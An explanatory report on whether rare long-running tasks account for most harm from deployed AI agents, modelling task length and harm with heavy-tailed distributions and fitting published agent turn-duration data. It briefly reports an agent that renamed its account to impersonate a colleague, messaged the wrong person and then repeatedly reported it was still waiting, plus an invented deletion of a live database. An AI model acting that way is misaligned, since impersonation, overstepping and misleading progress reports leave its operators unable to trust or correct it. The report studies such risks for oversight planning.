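# Whether rare long tasks cause most of the harm from deployed AI agents

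## Tasks, harm and heavy tails

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. Most current agents consist of a language model and a *harness*, ordinary software that gives the model its context, carries out its tool calls and tracks progress. A programmer might ask an agent to fix one line of code, read the change a minute later and accept it. The programmer might also hand the agent a whole project on Friday evening, with permission to install software, spend money on a cloud account and write to systems that colleagues use, and come back on Monday. The agent has little chance to do damage during the one-line fix, but over the weekend it may take thousands of actions before anyone looks.

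Even if AI agents in real use handle far more one-line fixes than weekend-long projects, the rare long tasks may still cause most of the harm. Whether they do affects where developers and their customers should put their effort. If long tasks cause most of the harm, safety tests made up of short tasks are testing the wrong thing, and human reviewers should spend their limited attention on long runs. That focus would leave most of the harm unaddressed if long tasks cause little of it.

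### Three claims that travel together

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running work that the company had given to some of its own staff. OpenAI writes that such a model's persistence creates more opportunities for unwanted actions, and that evaluations designed for shorter tasks may miss them. It paused access after seeing failures that its existing tests had not captured, then built new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. This is first-hand evidence that long-running models can go wrong in new ways, but it does not show what share of all harm comes from long tasks.

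It helps to pull the claims apart:

- Concentration: a few events account for most of the harm.
- Length: those events happen in long tasks.
- Averages: an average benchmark score does not reveal them.

Most of the harm can come from a few runs without those runs being long, as an invented example shows. A company runs its agent 10,000 times in a month; 9,900 runs finish within five minutes and 100 last a day or more. Each long run causes 500 dollars of waste or damage, for a total of 50,000 dollars. Small mistakes in the short runs add another 10,000 dollars. Then one short run, told to clear out old test records, deletes the live customer database in its second action, which costs the company one million dollars. That run accounts for 94% of the month's harm, and the long runs for less than 5%.

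If the deletion had happened in one of the long runs instead, the long runs' share of the harm would jump to 99%, but the list of losses would look almost the same. So even a detailed list of losses can't show whether long tasks cause most of the harm unless it also records how long each task was. Long tasks could also cause most of the harm without much of it being concentrated in a few events. For example, a fifth of all runs might be long and each do about the same moderate damage, so that no single event stood out.

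The claim about averages is also separate. If each of the 10,000 runs is scored as a pass or a fail, the deletion lowers the score by one hundredth of a percentage point, whether it took two actions or two thousand. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns that a system can perform excellently on average while hiding rare but severe failures, and that argument does not depend on how long a task takes. Rare harm does not require long tasks either. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, observe that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. They study what models write rather than what agents do, but a single query is about as short as a task can get, and volume alone is enough to produce the worst case.

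### Runs, harmful acts and expected harm

A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from its first action until it stops. A *harmful act* is an action by the agent that causes damage or breaches a limit that people have set for it, whether or not the task succeeds. The last clause matters because most benchmarks record success, and an agent can leak a password while completing its task or fail the task without doing any harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, treating an unauthorised disclosure as a safety failure whatever the final answer, but a badly formed tool call as an error the agent can recover from.

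*Severity* is the amount of damage a harmful act does. *Expected harm* is the chance of a harmful act multiplied by its average severity, which allows very different risks to be compared. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million and a 1 in 10 chance of losing $1,000 both have an expected harm of $100 per run.

When a loss is rare but severe, a small change in its probability can turn an average gain into an average loss. Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, gives the example of a bet with a 99.9% chance of winning 15 dollars and a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000. On average the player gains about 5 dollars. If the chance of losing rises to 0.3%, the player loses about 15 dollars on average. Few people could tell the two bets apart by playing a hundred rounds.

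### How long is a long task?

There are at least three sensible answers, and they can disagree badly.

*Skilled-human time* is how long a person with the right expertise would need for a task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a widely used set of measurements. People attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (an average less affected by one very slow person than the ordinary mean is). For some tasks without reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. METR thinks its figures are probably too high, because a professional doing similar work in an everyday job would know much more of the context. A two-hour "time horizon" describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how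 long the agent works, though it is commonly misread as meaning that the model can act alone for two hours.

*Running time* is the clock time from the agent's first action to its last. The *number of actions* is the total of its tool calls, edits, clicks and messages. The figures below are invented, but they resemble what one would expect to see.

| Job | Skilled-human time | Running time | Actions |
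|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two 400-page contracts and list the differences | 2 days | 5 minutes | 3 |
| Wait for a long computation, then email the result | 5 minutes | 14 hours | 4 |
| Book a room through a badly built website, click by click | 3 minutes | 15 minutes | 90 |

A task can be long on one measure and short on another. Wang and colleagues describe a real run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions. Only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and those two actions caused all the damage.

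That run was also long because it went wrong. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so the observed length of a run partly reflects its failures. Finding more errors in long runs therefore does not by itself show that length causes errors. Skilled-human time avoids this problem because people measure it without the agent, but it is the measure furthest from what an operator can see. Running time measures how long an agent may go without supervision. The number of actions measures how many chances it had to do harm, though most actions may be harmless, like reading a file. Evidence about one measure does not apply to another without further argument.

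A task can be short on all three and still matter. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* uses email as its example of a short task, since most emails take less than an hour to write. An agent can send the wrong attachment to the wrong person in one action.

### Heavy tails

The concentration claim is about the shape of a distribution, and the simplest way to describe that shape is the *survival function*, S(x), which gives the share of cases larger than x. If one run in ten lasts more than an hour, S(1 hour) = 0.1. The *tail* is the part of the distribution where x is large. In a *heavy tail*, S(x) falls more slowly than exponentially, so a few extreme cases can make up much of the total.

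Human height does not have a heavy tail. Hendrycks points out that the tallest 10% of a group have not much more than 10% of the group's total height. Musicians' income is heavy-tailed, and he reports that the most successful 1% of artists take around 77% of all artists' revenue. This 77% is a *top share*, the part of a total that comes from a given fraction of cases, counting the largest first. For harm, it is the part that comes from a given fraction of tasks, counting either the most harmful or the longest first.

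Three standard distributions cover most of what one needs. Take running time as the example, with an average of one hour in each case.

In an *exponential* distribution, S(x) = e^(−x/m), where m is the mean. The same proportion of the remaining runs ends in each hour. With a mean of one hour, 37% of runs last beyond the first hour, 37% of those last beyond the second, and so on. Very long runs almost never happen. Statisticians use the exponential distribution as the borderline for defining heavy tails.

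A quantity has a *lognormal* distribution when its logarithm follows a bell curve. Such distributions tend to arise when many independent factors multiply together. The parameter σ gives the spread of the logarithm, and a larger σ means a longer tail.

In a *Pareto* distribution, S(x) = (x₀/x)^α, where x₀ is the smallest possible value. Doubling x always cuts S(x) by the same factor, whether from one hour to two or from 100 hours to 200. With α = 1.2, each doubling leaves 44% of the runs. When x is task length, α is the *length exponent*: it says how fast tasks become rarer as they get longer, and a smaller α means more long tasks. (Some authors use a different convention. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, for instance, the exponent is larger by one, so the figure of about 2.1 for American fortunes there corresponds to α = 1.1.)

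| Distribution, mean 1 hour | Median | Over 10 hours | Over 100 hours | Over 1,000 hours | Share of all hours in the longest 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 42 minutes | 1 in 22,000 | practically never | practically never | 5.6% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 8 minutes | 1 in 64 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 240,000 | 37% |
| Pareto, α = 1.2, x₀ = 10 minutes | 18 minutes | 1 in 136 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 34,000 | 46% |

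The top shares in the last column come from formulas that economists and physicists use for incomes. For the exponential case, *Applications of physics to finance and economics* gives x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) as the share of the total held by the bottom fraction x. At x = 0.99, this is 94.4%, which leaves 5.6% for the top 1%.

For the lognormal, *Measuring social inequality with quantitative methodology* (2014) gives formulas for the number of cases above a threshold and the amount they hold. Dividing that amount by the mean gives a top 1% share of Φ(σ − 2.33), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and 1% of the bell curve lies above 2.33. This share is 37% at σ = 2 and 9% at σ = 1.

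In a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the top fraction p holds p^(1 − 1/α) of the total, as *Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents in the United States, 1916-2019* (2022) derives. With p = 0.01 and α = 1.2, the top 1% holds 0.01^(1/6), or 46%, of the total. According to the same paper, if only the upper tail is Pareto, the relation still holds for small p, up to a constant factor.

The same arithmetic works for quantities other than hours. If dollars of loss replace hours, the last column gives the share of all losses that comes from the worst 1% of runs. If every hour of running carried the same expected harm, the last column, measured in hours, would also give the share of harm from the longest 1% of runs. That share would be different if the chance or severity of harm varied with run length in some other way.

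The two heavy tails are harder to tell apart than the table might suggest. At 100 hours the lognormal and the Pareto agree to within a few percent. They diverge at 1,000 hours, where a company with 10,000 runs on record would probably have no data. The "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the cases hold four fifths of the total, can't distinguish them either, because a Pareto distribution with α = 1.16 and a lognormal with σ = 1.68 both fit it exactly. Yet the top 1% holds 53% of the total in the Pareto case and 26% in the lognormal one. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives a similar caution, with examples of widely spread quantities that do not follow a power law. The abundance of North American bird species is probably lognormal, and the sizes of forest fires may follow a power law only up to a point, beyond which larger fires become rare much faster.

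### Infinite means and real limits

The mean of a Pareto distribution is x₀ · α/(α − 1) for α above 1, and it grows without bound as α falls towards 1. For α of 1 or less the mean is infinite, even though any actual list of losses has a finite average.

In practice, this means the average keeps rising as records accumulate, mostly in sudden jumps. The largest of n cases is typically about the value that only one case in n exceeds. Setting S(x) = 1/n gives x = x₀ · n^(1/α). With α = 0.8, ten times as many cases bring a largest case about 18 times as big, so the largest loss grows faster than the number of losses. An average from one year of data is then a poor guide to the next year. Exponents this low do occur in data. Converted to the convention used here, the estimates in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* are about 0.8 for both the intensity of wars between 1816 and 1980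 and the intensity of solar flares.

Some standard tools of risk management stop working at that point. For example, financial regulators use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, to guide how much capital a firm should hold. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) warns that this average can be infinite, which would imply a capital requirement no firm could meet.

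Real losses, however, always have an upper limit. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) lists several such limits: a firm cannot lose more than its capital, a war cannot kill more people than there are, and environmental damage is limited by the size of the planet. A quantity with an upper limit has a finite mean, so the infinite mean comes only from extending the curve past the largest possible loss.

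A limit on losses makes the mean finite, but the mean can still depend heavily on the limit, which the data may not reveal. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8 and a minimum of 1,000 dollars, and every loss above some limit is counted as equal to the limit. The mean loss is about 27,500 dollars with a limit of 10 million dollars, 75,000 with a limit of a billion, and 311,000 with a limit of a trillion. The median is about 2,400 in every case. In 1,000 recorded losses, the largest would typically be between five and six million dollars, below all three limits, so the records would look much the same whichever limit applied. Taleb and Cirillo therefore set the limit using outside knowledge. They use a logarithmic transformation to make the bounded scale unbounded, fit the tail there, and convert back to get what they call the "shadow" mean, because it is not directly visible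 in the data.

For AI agents, the choice of limit also depends on whose losses are counted. A firm's capital caps what the firm can lose, but its agent may cause larger losses for customers and strangers. Caps on single events can also understate the total possible loss. Taleb and Cirillo give the example of a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers. Each of its contracts has a maximum payout, but if it holds many contracts on the same source of risk, those maximums add up. Spending limits on individual agent runs add up in the same way if thousands of runs share one model and one flaw.

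## The condition under which long tasks carry most of the harm

Take all of an agent's runs and sort them by task length into bands: one to two minutes, two to four, four to eight, and so on. The expected harm of a run picked at random is then a sum over the bands:

expected harm per run = Σ (share of runs in the band) × (chance of a harmful act) × (average severity)

Long tasks are rare, so their first factor is small. They cause most of the harm only if the other two factors are large enough to offset this.

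Most of this formula is standard. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) finds the same definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many product-safety standards are based. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the most straightforward reading of "combination" is probability times severity, summed over possible events. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the volume of attacks by their chance of success and the harm per success, then adds the results across the different routes to harm. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, split the harm from a single agent session into chance, severity and "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts or dollars within the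 agent's reach. The formula in this report includes blast radius in severity and sums over task lengths.

Suppose runs fall into two bands by length, and each run in the longer band, a fraction q of all runs, carries R times the expected harm of a run in the shorter band. The longer band's share of all expected harm is qR / (qR + 1 − q), which passes one half when R exceeds (1 − q)/q. The longest 1% of runs cause most of the harm only if they are, on average, more than 99 times as harmful as the rest, while the longest 10% need to be more than 9 times as harmful.

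### The share formula

To see when a ratio like 99 could arise, one needs to say how frequency, chance and severity change with length. The following model is an illustration, not a published finding, and its exponents are not measurements. It makes three assumptions:

- Task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, S(x) = (x₀/x)^α.
- The chance of a harmful act grows as x^β. With β = 1, a task twice as long has twice the chance.
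- Average severity grows as x^γ. With γ = 0, harmful acts in long tasks do no more damage than those in short ones.

Each doubling of length multiplies the number of runs by 2^(−α) and the expected harm of each run by 2^(β+γ). The total harm in a band is therefore 2^(β+γ−α) times the total in the band below. With α = 1.5 and β+γ = 1, each band has 35% as many runs as the one below and each run carries twice the expected harm, so the band's total harm is 71% of the previous band's. If β+γ is less than α, the totals shrink with each band and their sum is finite.

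The exact share takes one integral. Let h₀ be the expected harm of the shortest runs. The density of task lengths is αx₀^α / x^(α+1), so runs longer than some length L contribute

∫ h₀ (x/x₀)^(β+γ) · αx₀^α / x^(α+1) dx, from L to infinity, = h₀ · α/(α−β−γ) · (L/x₀)^(β+γ−α)

Setting L = x₀ gives the total. Dividing by it leaves (L/x₀)^(β+γ−α) as the share from runs longer than L. The longest fraction q of runs starts where (x₀/L)^α = q, which means L/x₀ = q^(−1/α). Substituting this gives

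share of expected harm from the longest fraction q = q^(1 − (β+γ)/α)

When β+γ = 1, harm is proportional to length, and this reduces to the Pareto top-share formula from the previous section. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) derives that formula in the same way. In general, expected harm per run is itself Pareto-distributed, with exponent α/(β+γ).

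With α = 1.5, the shares are:

| β+γ | Longest 10% of runs | Longest 1% | Longest 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 46% | 22% | 10% |
| 1.4 | 86% | 74% | 63% |

For the longest 1% of tasks to cause more than half the harm, β+γ must exceed about 0.85α, which is 1.27 in this case. For the longest 10%, it must exceed 0.70α, or 1.05. So at this α, neither group causes more than half the harm if harm grows only in proportion to length. The shares depend heavily on α. With β+γ = 1, the longest 1% cause 46% of the harm at α = 1.2 but only 10% at α = 2.

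Ordinary computing jobs give some idea of how low α can go. *Two-Stagification* (2025) analyses 4.4 million jobs run on a Google cluster over 31 days. Of these jobs, 99% used less than 32 seconds of processor time, 99.9% less than 453 seconds and 99.99% less than 4,974 seconds. Each time the share of jobs above the threshold falls tenfold, the threshold rises, first by a factor of 14 and then by a factor of 11. These factors correspond to α of about 0.87 and 0.96. Agents' tasks may be distributed quite differently.

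An operator that estimates the share from its own records will tend to underestimate it. Taleb and Douady simulated a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.1, in which the top 1% truly holds 66% of the total. Samples of 1,000 cases gave 41% on average, and samples of 100 million still gave only 61%. The bias would be worse for the bottom row of the table, where the effective exponent is 1.5/1.4, or about 1.07. Uncertainty about α also raises the expected share. If α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the average share of the longest 1% at β+γ = 1 is 30%, compared with 22% at α = 1.5.

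The formula also shows why one can't average chance and severity separately and then multiply them. If β = γ = 0.7, the average chance of harm and the average severity are each 1.9 times their values for the shortest runs. Multiplying these averages gives an expected harm of 3.5 times h₀, but the true figure is 15 times h₀, because the runs most likely to cause harm also cause the most severe harm. Nagaraj and Lee warn of the same error when an attacker raises chance, severity and blast radius together. Averaging severity over the harmful acts that occurred avoids the error, because long runs then count in proportion to how often they go wrong.

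### When the longest tasks set the total

If β+γ equals α, every band contributes the same harm, and the total keeps growing as longer bands are added. If β+γ exceeds α, each band contributes more than the one before. The integral is then infinite, and in practice the longest tasks that exist determine the total.

Suppose the shortest tasks take one minute, α = 1.5 and β+γ = 2. If an operator raises its agents' time limit from 100 minutes to a week, the expected harm per run rises about elevenfold, even though only one run in a thousand lasts longer than 100 minutes. A safety record from before the change would be almost useless for predicting the harm after it.

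Other quantities behave the same way. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that when the exponent is below the critical value, the share held by even the top 1% approaches 100% as the number of cases grows. The exponent for American family names is just below that value, and about 75% of the population have one of the most common 1% of names.

It's easy to assume this regime without checking the exponents, as the blog post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* does in its example of a fire insurer. The insurer faces claims of around 5 million dollars once a year, 25 million once a decade and, in general, N million every N^1.5 months. The post concludes that the expected loss is infinite, and stays infinite even after the company has prevented 95% of fires by fixing each problem as it comes up. But those frequencies correspond to α = 1.5, for which the mean is finite. An infinite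 mean would need α of 1 or less. If the pattern starts at one million dollars, the smallest 95% of fires account for 63% of the losses, so preventing them would be well worth the effort. Even if α were 1 or less, the insurer's expected loss would be finite because, as readers replied, its liability has a hard cap.

### Limits on chance and severity

A power law for the chance of harm must eventually fail as tasks get longer, because a chance cannot exceed 1. If each action has the same small chance h of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful act in T actions is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Nagaraj and Lee use this formula for an agent's session. With h = 0.001, the chance is 9.5% for 100 actions, 18% for 200, 63% for 1,000 and 86% for 2,000. So β is close to 1 for short tasks and falls towards 0 as tasks get longer.

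Nagaraj and Lee also write, mistakenly, that doubling T raises the chance of harm "super-linearly" when h is small. If the chance for T actions is P, the chance for 2T is P(2 − P), which is never more than double. For β to exceed 1, the chance of harm per action has to rise as the task goes on.

The ceiling can greatly reduce the share of harm that comes from the longest tasks. Without it, the longest 1% of tasks carry 74% of the harm when α = 1.5, β = 1 and γ = 0.4. Suppose the shortest task lasts one minute and the chance rises in proportion to length until it reaches 1. If it reaches 1 at 1,000 minutes, the share falls to 51%. If it reaches 1 at 100 minutes, the share falls to 38%.

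However, an agent can commit more than one harmful act in a run. If each act does the same damage and nobody stops the run, expected damage stays proportional to the number of actions at any run length. As runs get longer, the chance of at least one harmful act levels off, but the damage per affected run starts to grow, so β falls, γ rises and their sum stays at 1. The limit on that chance reduces long tasks' share of the harm only if something ends the run, or at least stops the damage, after the first harmful act.

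A ceiling on severity works differently. With β = γ = 1 and α = 1.5, total harm is infinite if severity has no limit. If severity stops rising at some task length while the chance stays well below 1, the total is finite, but the longest 1% of tasks can still carry most of it. Their share is 94% if severity levels off at 1,000 minutes, 81% at 100 minutes, and 40% at 10 minutes. The share therefore depends on how long a task has to be before an agent can do the worst damage available to it. If an agent can do that damage in its first few minutes, a longer run only gives it more chances to do so.

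The Pareto assumption matters less. If task lengths are lognormal instead, the longest 1% of tasks cause a share Φ((β+γ)σ − 2.33) of the harm, where σ is the standard deviation of log task length. With σ = 2, this share is 9%, 37% and 68% for β+γ of 0.5, 1 and 1.4. The pattern is similar to the Pareto case, but total harm is finite for any values of the exponents.

### Concentrated in a few events, spread over all lengths

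The share formula uses only the average severity at each length. Two tasks of equal length may do very different amounts of damage, and this variation makes the harm much more concentrated in a few events without changing the share of harm that comes from long tasks.

Suppose α = 1.5, β = 1 and γ = 0. The longest 1% of runs then carry 22% of the expected harm. Suppose also that the severity of each harmful act follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.2 at every task length. The worst 1% of harmful acts then do 46% of all the damage, but only 22% of those acts happen in the longest 1% of runs, because severity doesn't depend on length.

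Economists would use a Lorenz curve, which ranks cases by the quantity being measured, to find the share of harm in the most harmful 1% of runs. For the share of harm in the longest 1%, they would use a concentration curve, which ranks cases by a different variable, as when people's health is plotted by income. The longest 1% of runs cannot account for more harm than the most harmful 1%, and the two shares are equal only if the longest runs are also the most harmful.

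A factor other than length, such as an attack, may explain which runs go badly. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, with invented parameters, an attacker targets 3% of an agent's sessions, and these make up 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. An attacker can also reach an agent during a two-minute job. If attacks cause most of the harm, sorting runs by whether the agent reads text from strangers would find far more of it than sorting them by length.

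### Risk per task and share of the total

In the example above, the longest 1% of runs have 22 times the average risk but account for less than a quarter of the harm. Epidemiologists have known of a similar pattern in disease for decades. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished a "high-risk" strategy, which protects susceptible individuals, from a population strategy, which tries to control the causes of disease across everyone. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* summarises his point that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases than a small number at high risk. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high‐risk screening*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues found this pattern in a population followed for 29 years. Most people at high risk did not develop dementia, and most future cases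 will arise among people at normal risk.

So "long tasks are dangerous" and "long tasks cause most of the harm" are different claims, and they matter for different decisions.

Permissions depend on risk per task. A company deciding whether to give an agent write access to its customer database for a weekend-long project has to consider the harm the agent might do with the access and how useful the access is. The share of all harm worldwide that such runs cause makes no difference to this decision. The company might reasonably refuse the access whether that share is 5% or 75%.

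The decision to release an agent depends mostly on total harm, which is risk per task times the number of tasks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes estimating expected annual damage, which regulators or developers can compare with a threshold. Gasiola and colleagues note that a harm can look improbable per interaction and very probable per year. For example, if an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful act per run, a million runs a year would produce about ten such acts. They also argue that the AI Act puts severity first and bans some practices however unlikely the harm is, so low expected harm would not always be enough to justify release. For a decision about long-running use, the relevant total is the harm those runs would add, set against their benefits, and that harm could be unacceptable even if it is a small share of a very large total.

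An insurer needs to know the risk per task to set a fair premium, because one customer may run only short tasks and another only long ones. It also needs to know how much it could lose at once, which it can't work out from the risk per task or the share of total harm. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so a single defect could lead many customers to file claims at the same time.

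The share of total harm matters most when allocating the test budget, because tests can only reduce harm in the kinds of task they cover. But checking time matters too. Suppose that checking a run takes time in proportion to its length and catches the same fraction of harm at any length. The harm prevented per hour of checking then scales as length to the power β+γ−1. At β+γ = 1, an hour of checking prevents as much harm on long runs as on short ones, whatever share of the harm the long runs cause. Above 1, checking long runs first prevents more harm per hour, even if they cause well under half of the total. For instance, at β+γ = 1.2 and α = 1.5, the longest 1% of runs cause only 40% of the harm, but checking a run 100 times as long prevents 2.5 times as much harm per hour.

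## How long deployed agents work and what they are allowed to do

Applying the share formula to real agents requires knowing how long they work. The most detailed public evidence is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two sources. One is Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, where Anthropic can follow a piece of work from beginning to end. The other is its public API, through which thousands of customers run their own agents on Claude models. There, Anthropic sees individual tool calls but can't reliably link them into runs. The study therefore has durations for Claude Code and risk scores for the API, and nobody can match one to the other.

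### Most turns end within a minute

Anthropic measured the length of *turns* in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts work on a user's message and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and over several months it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

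After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests two reasons: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have moved from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. The earlier rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably did not cause all of it. If so, the length of the longest turns can change when the users or their tasks change, even if the model stays the same.

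Anthropic also argues that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete, half the time, tasks that take skilled humans nearly five hours with the 99.9th percentile turn, which lasts about 42 minutes. But the five hours are human working time and the 42 minutes are running time, as Anthropic notes, so the gap is weak evidence of unused autonomy.

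### Two curves through the same two points

The 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes is 60 times the median of 45 seconds. These two numbers are enough to fit either a Pareto or a lognormal distribution.

The share of turns still running falls by a factor of 500, from one half to one in a thousand, as duration rises by a factor of 60. If durations follow a Pareto distribution, 60^α = 500, so α = ln 500 / ln 60 = 1.52. If they follow a lognormal distribution, the 99.9th percentile of log duration is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, so σ = ln 60 / 3.09 = 1.32.

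| | Pareto, α = 1.52 | Lognormal, σ = 1.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 2.2 minutes | 4.1 minutes |
| 99th percentile | 10 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 99.9th percentile (fitted) | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Duration that one turn in a million exceeds | 71 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Harm in the longest 1%, if proportional to duration | 21% | 16% |
| Harm in the longest 1%, if proportional to duration squared | no finite answer | 63% |

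If harm grows in proportion to duration, the choice between the Pareto and lognormal fits makes little difference, and the longest 1% of turns account for far less than half the harm under both. For them to account for half, the combined exponent β+γ would have to exceed 1.3 under the Pareto fit and about 1.8 under the lognormal.

If harm grows with the square of duration, the share caused by the longest 1% of turns depends heavily on which distribution is used. The share is 63% under the lognormal. On the Pareto fit, β+γ exceeds α, so the share also depends on the longest turn allowed. It is 74% if the operator stops every turn at one hour and 95% if the limit is one day. The average harm per turn is about five times as high with the one-day limit. Both limits lie above the 99.9th percentile of duration, so we couldn't tell from either fitted number which one applied.

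The two percentiles fix only the middle of the curve and one point far out, so estimates for longer turns depend on the assumed formula. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked for about 25 hours in a single run with full access to an empty project. About one turn in 200,000 would last that long on the Pareto fit to Anthropic's figures, compared with one in 200 million on the lognormal.

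Neither curve appears to be right. The Pareto fit implies that no turn is shorter than 28 seconds, which can't be true of a product that people also use for quick questions. The 99.9th percentile also nearly doubled. With a fixed median, that should have raised the 95th percentile by about 24% under the Pareto fit and 37% under the lognormal, but Anthropic reports that nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed relatively stable. There may be two groups of turns, a large one that hardly changed and a small one that grew longer or more common. If so, we could learn little about the small group, which is the one that matters here, from a single curve through the median.

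### More points on the curve

Two later datasets help check the distribution of turn lengths. Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics on software teams, published one of them in *AI Agent Autonomy*, using Claude Code records up to about April 2026. The median turn lasted 1 minute, the 95th percentile was 8 minutes, the 99th was 27 and the 99.9th was 94. One caption calls these session durations, but they match the article's figures for turns elsewhere. Jellyfish counts in minutes starting from one, so the median shows only that half of the turns were very short.

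A Pareto tail has the same exponent, α, throughout. In Jellyfish's figures, α is about 1.3 between the 95th and 99th percentiles and about 1.8 between the 99th and the 99.9th, so very long turns become rare faster than a Pareto would predict, as they do in a lognormal. Fitting both curves to only the median and the 99.9th percentile also favors the lognormal. It predicts a 99th percentile of 31 minutes and the Pareto predicts 17, compared with a measured 27.

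The other dataset is much larger. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.5 million sessions and 95 million turns of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent, from one week in June 2026. The median turn lasted 63 seconds, the 75th percentile was 163 seconds and the 90th was 392 seconds. The mean, which Anthropic and Jellyfish do not report, was 396 seconds, longer than nine out of ten turns.

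A lognormal distribution through the median and the 90th percentile has σ = 1.42. It predicts a 75th percentile of 165 seconds, which is very close to the measured value, but a mean of 174 seconds, which is less than half the measured value. So a curve can fit the lower 90% of turns very well and still miss more than half of the running time. A Pareto distribution through the same two points does no better, because its α is 0.88, which makes its mean infinite.

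The mean also gives an estimate of the longest turns' share of running time without assuming a curve. Half of the turns last at most 63 seconds, the next quarter at most 163 and the next 15% at most 392. Even if every turn in these groups lasted its group's maximum, the shortest 90% would contribute only 131 seconds to the mean of 396. The longest 10% of turns must therefore account for at least 67% of all running time, compared with 46% and 52% in the two fits to Anthropic's figures.

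This is the best evidence so far that agents spend most of their time on long turns, but there are two reasons for caution. First, a few faulty turns can greatly raise a mean. If one turn in a hundred had hung for six hours, that alone would explain the gap between 174 and 396 seconds. Second, some medians differ between the table and the text in Liu and colleagues (4.5 model calls per turn in one, 3 in the other), and the table may be based on the average turn in each session. The 67% would then refer to the sessions with the longest average turns.

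Researchers outside the companies can run similar checks on a smaller scale. SyFI, a project hosted at the University of Washington, offers a public dataset of 357,161 steps by Claude and Codex agents, with code that computes the mean, maximum and several percentiles of the time per request.

### A turn is not a task

A project that takes an afternoon may consist of twenty turns of a minute or two each, and would appear in turn data as twenty short pieces of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, finds that a typical session has about four turns. Claude takes around ten actions on average in response to each user message, and sometimes more than 100. People make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. In sessions where Claude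 also makes most of the planning decisions, it takes about 16 actions per turn, compared with eight where the user keeps control of the details.

Sessions are closer to tasks, but their durations overstate how long agents work. The median Copilot session lasted 4.2 minutes, and one in ten lasted about three hours or more. Most sessions contain several turns, and in a typical multi-turn session the agent spent 80% of the time waiting for the user.

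Long turns also include waiting. In a small sample of its longest turns, Jellyfish Research found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests, and another that checked on something every ten minutes and produced no output. Turns above the 99.9th percentile by duration produced 20 times as many commits (saved changes to code) as turns below the 90th. Jellyfish describes this as roughly proportional to duration, but its own percentiles imply that the longest turns lasted more than 22 times as long on average, and probably much more. If harm depends on the number of changes an agent makes, running time overstates the danger of the longest turns.

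Some estimates for Codex measure tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 80.6% of individual users had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than 30 minutes, and 70.2% had made at least one for more than an hour. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% had delegated a task of more than eight hours. A model made these estimates from a 0.1% sample of users.

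The figures count users, not tasks, so they show that many users have run long tasks but not what share of all tasks are long. If each user had made 500 requests, and a quarter of users had made one long request while the rest had made none, one request in 2,000 would be long.

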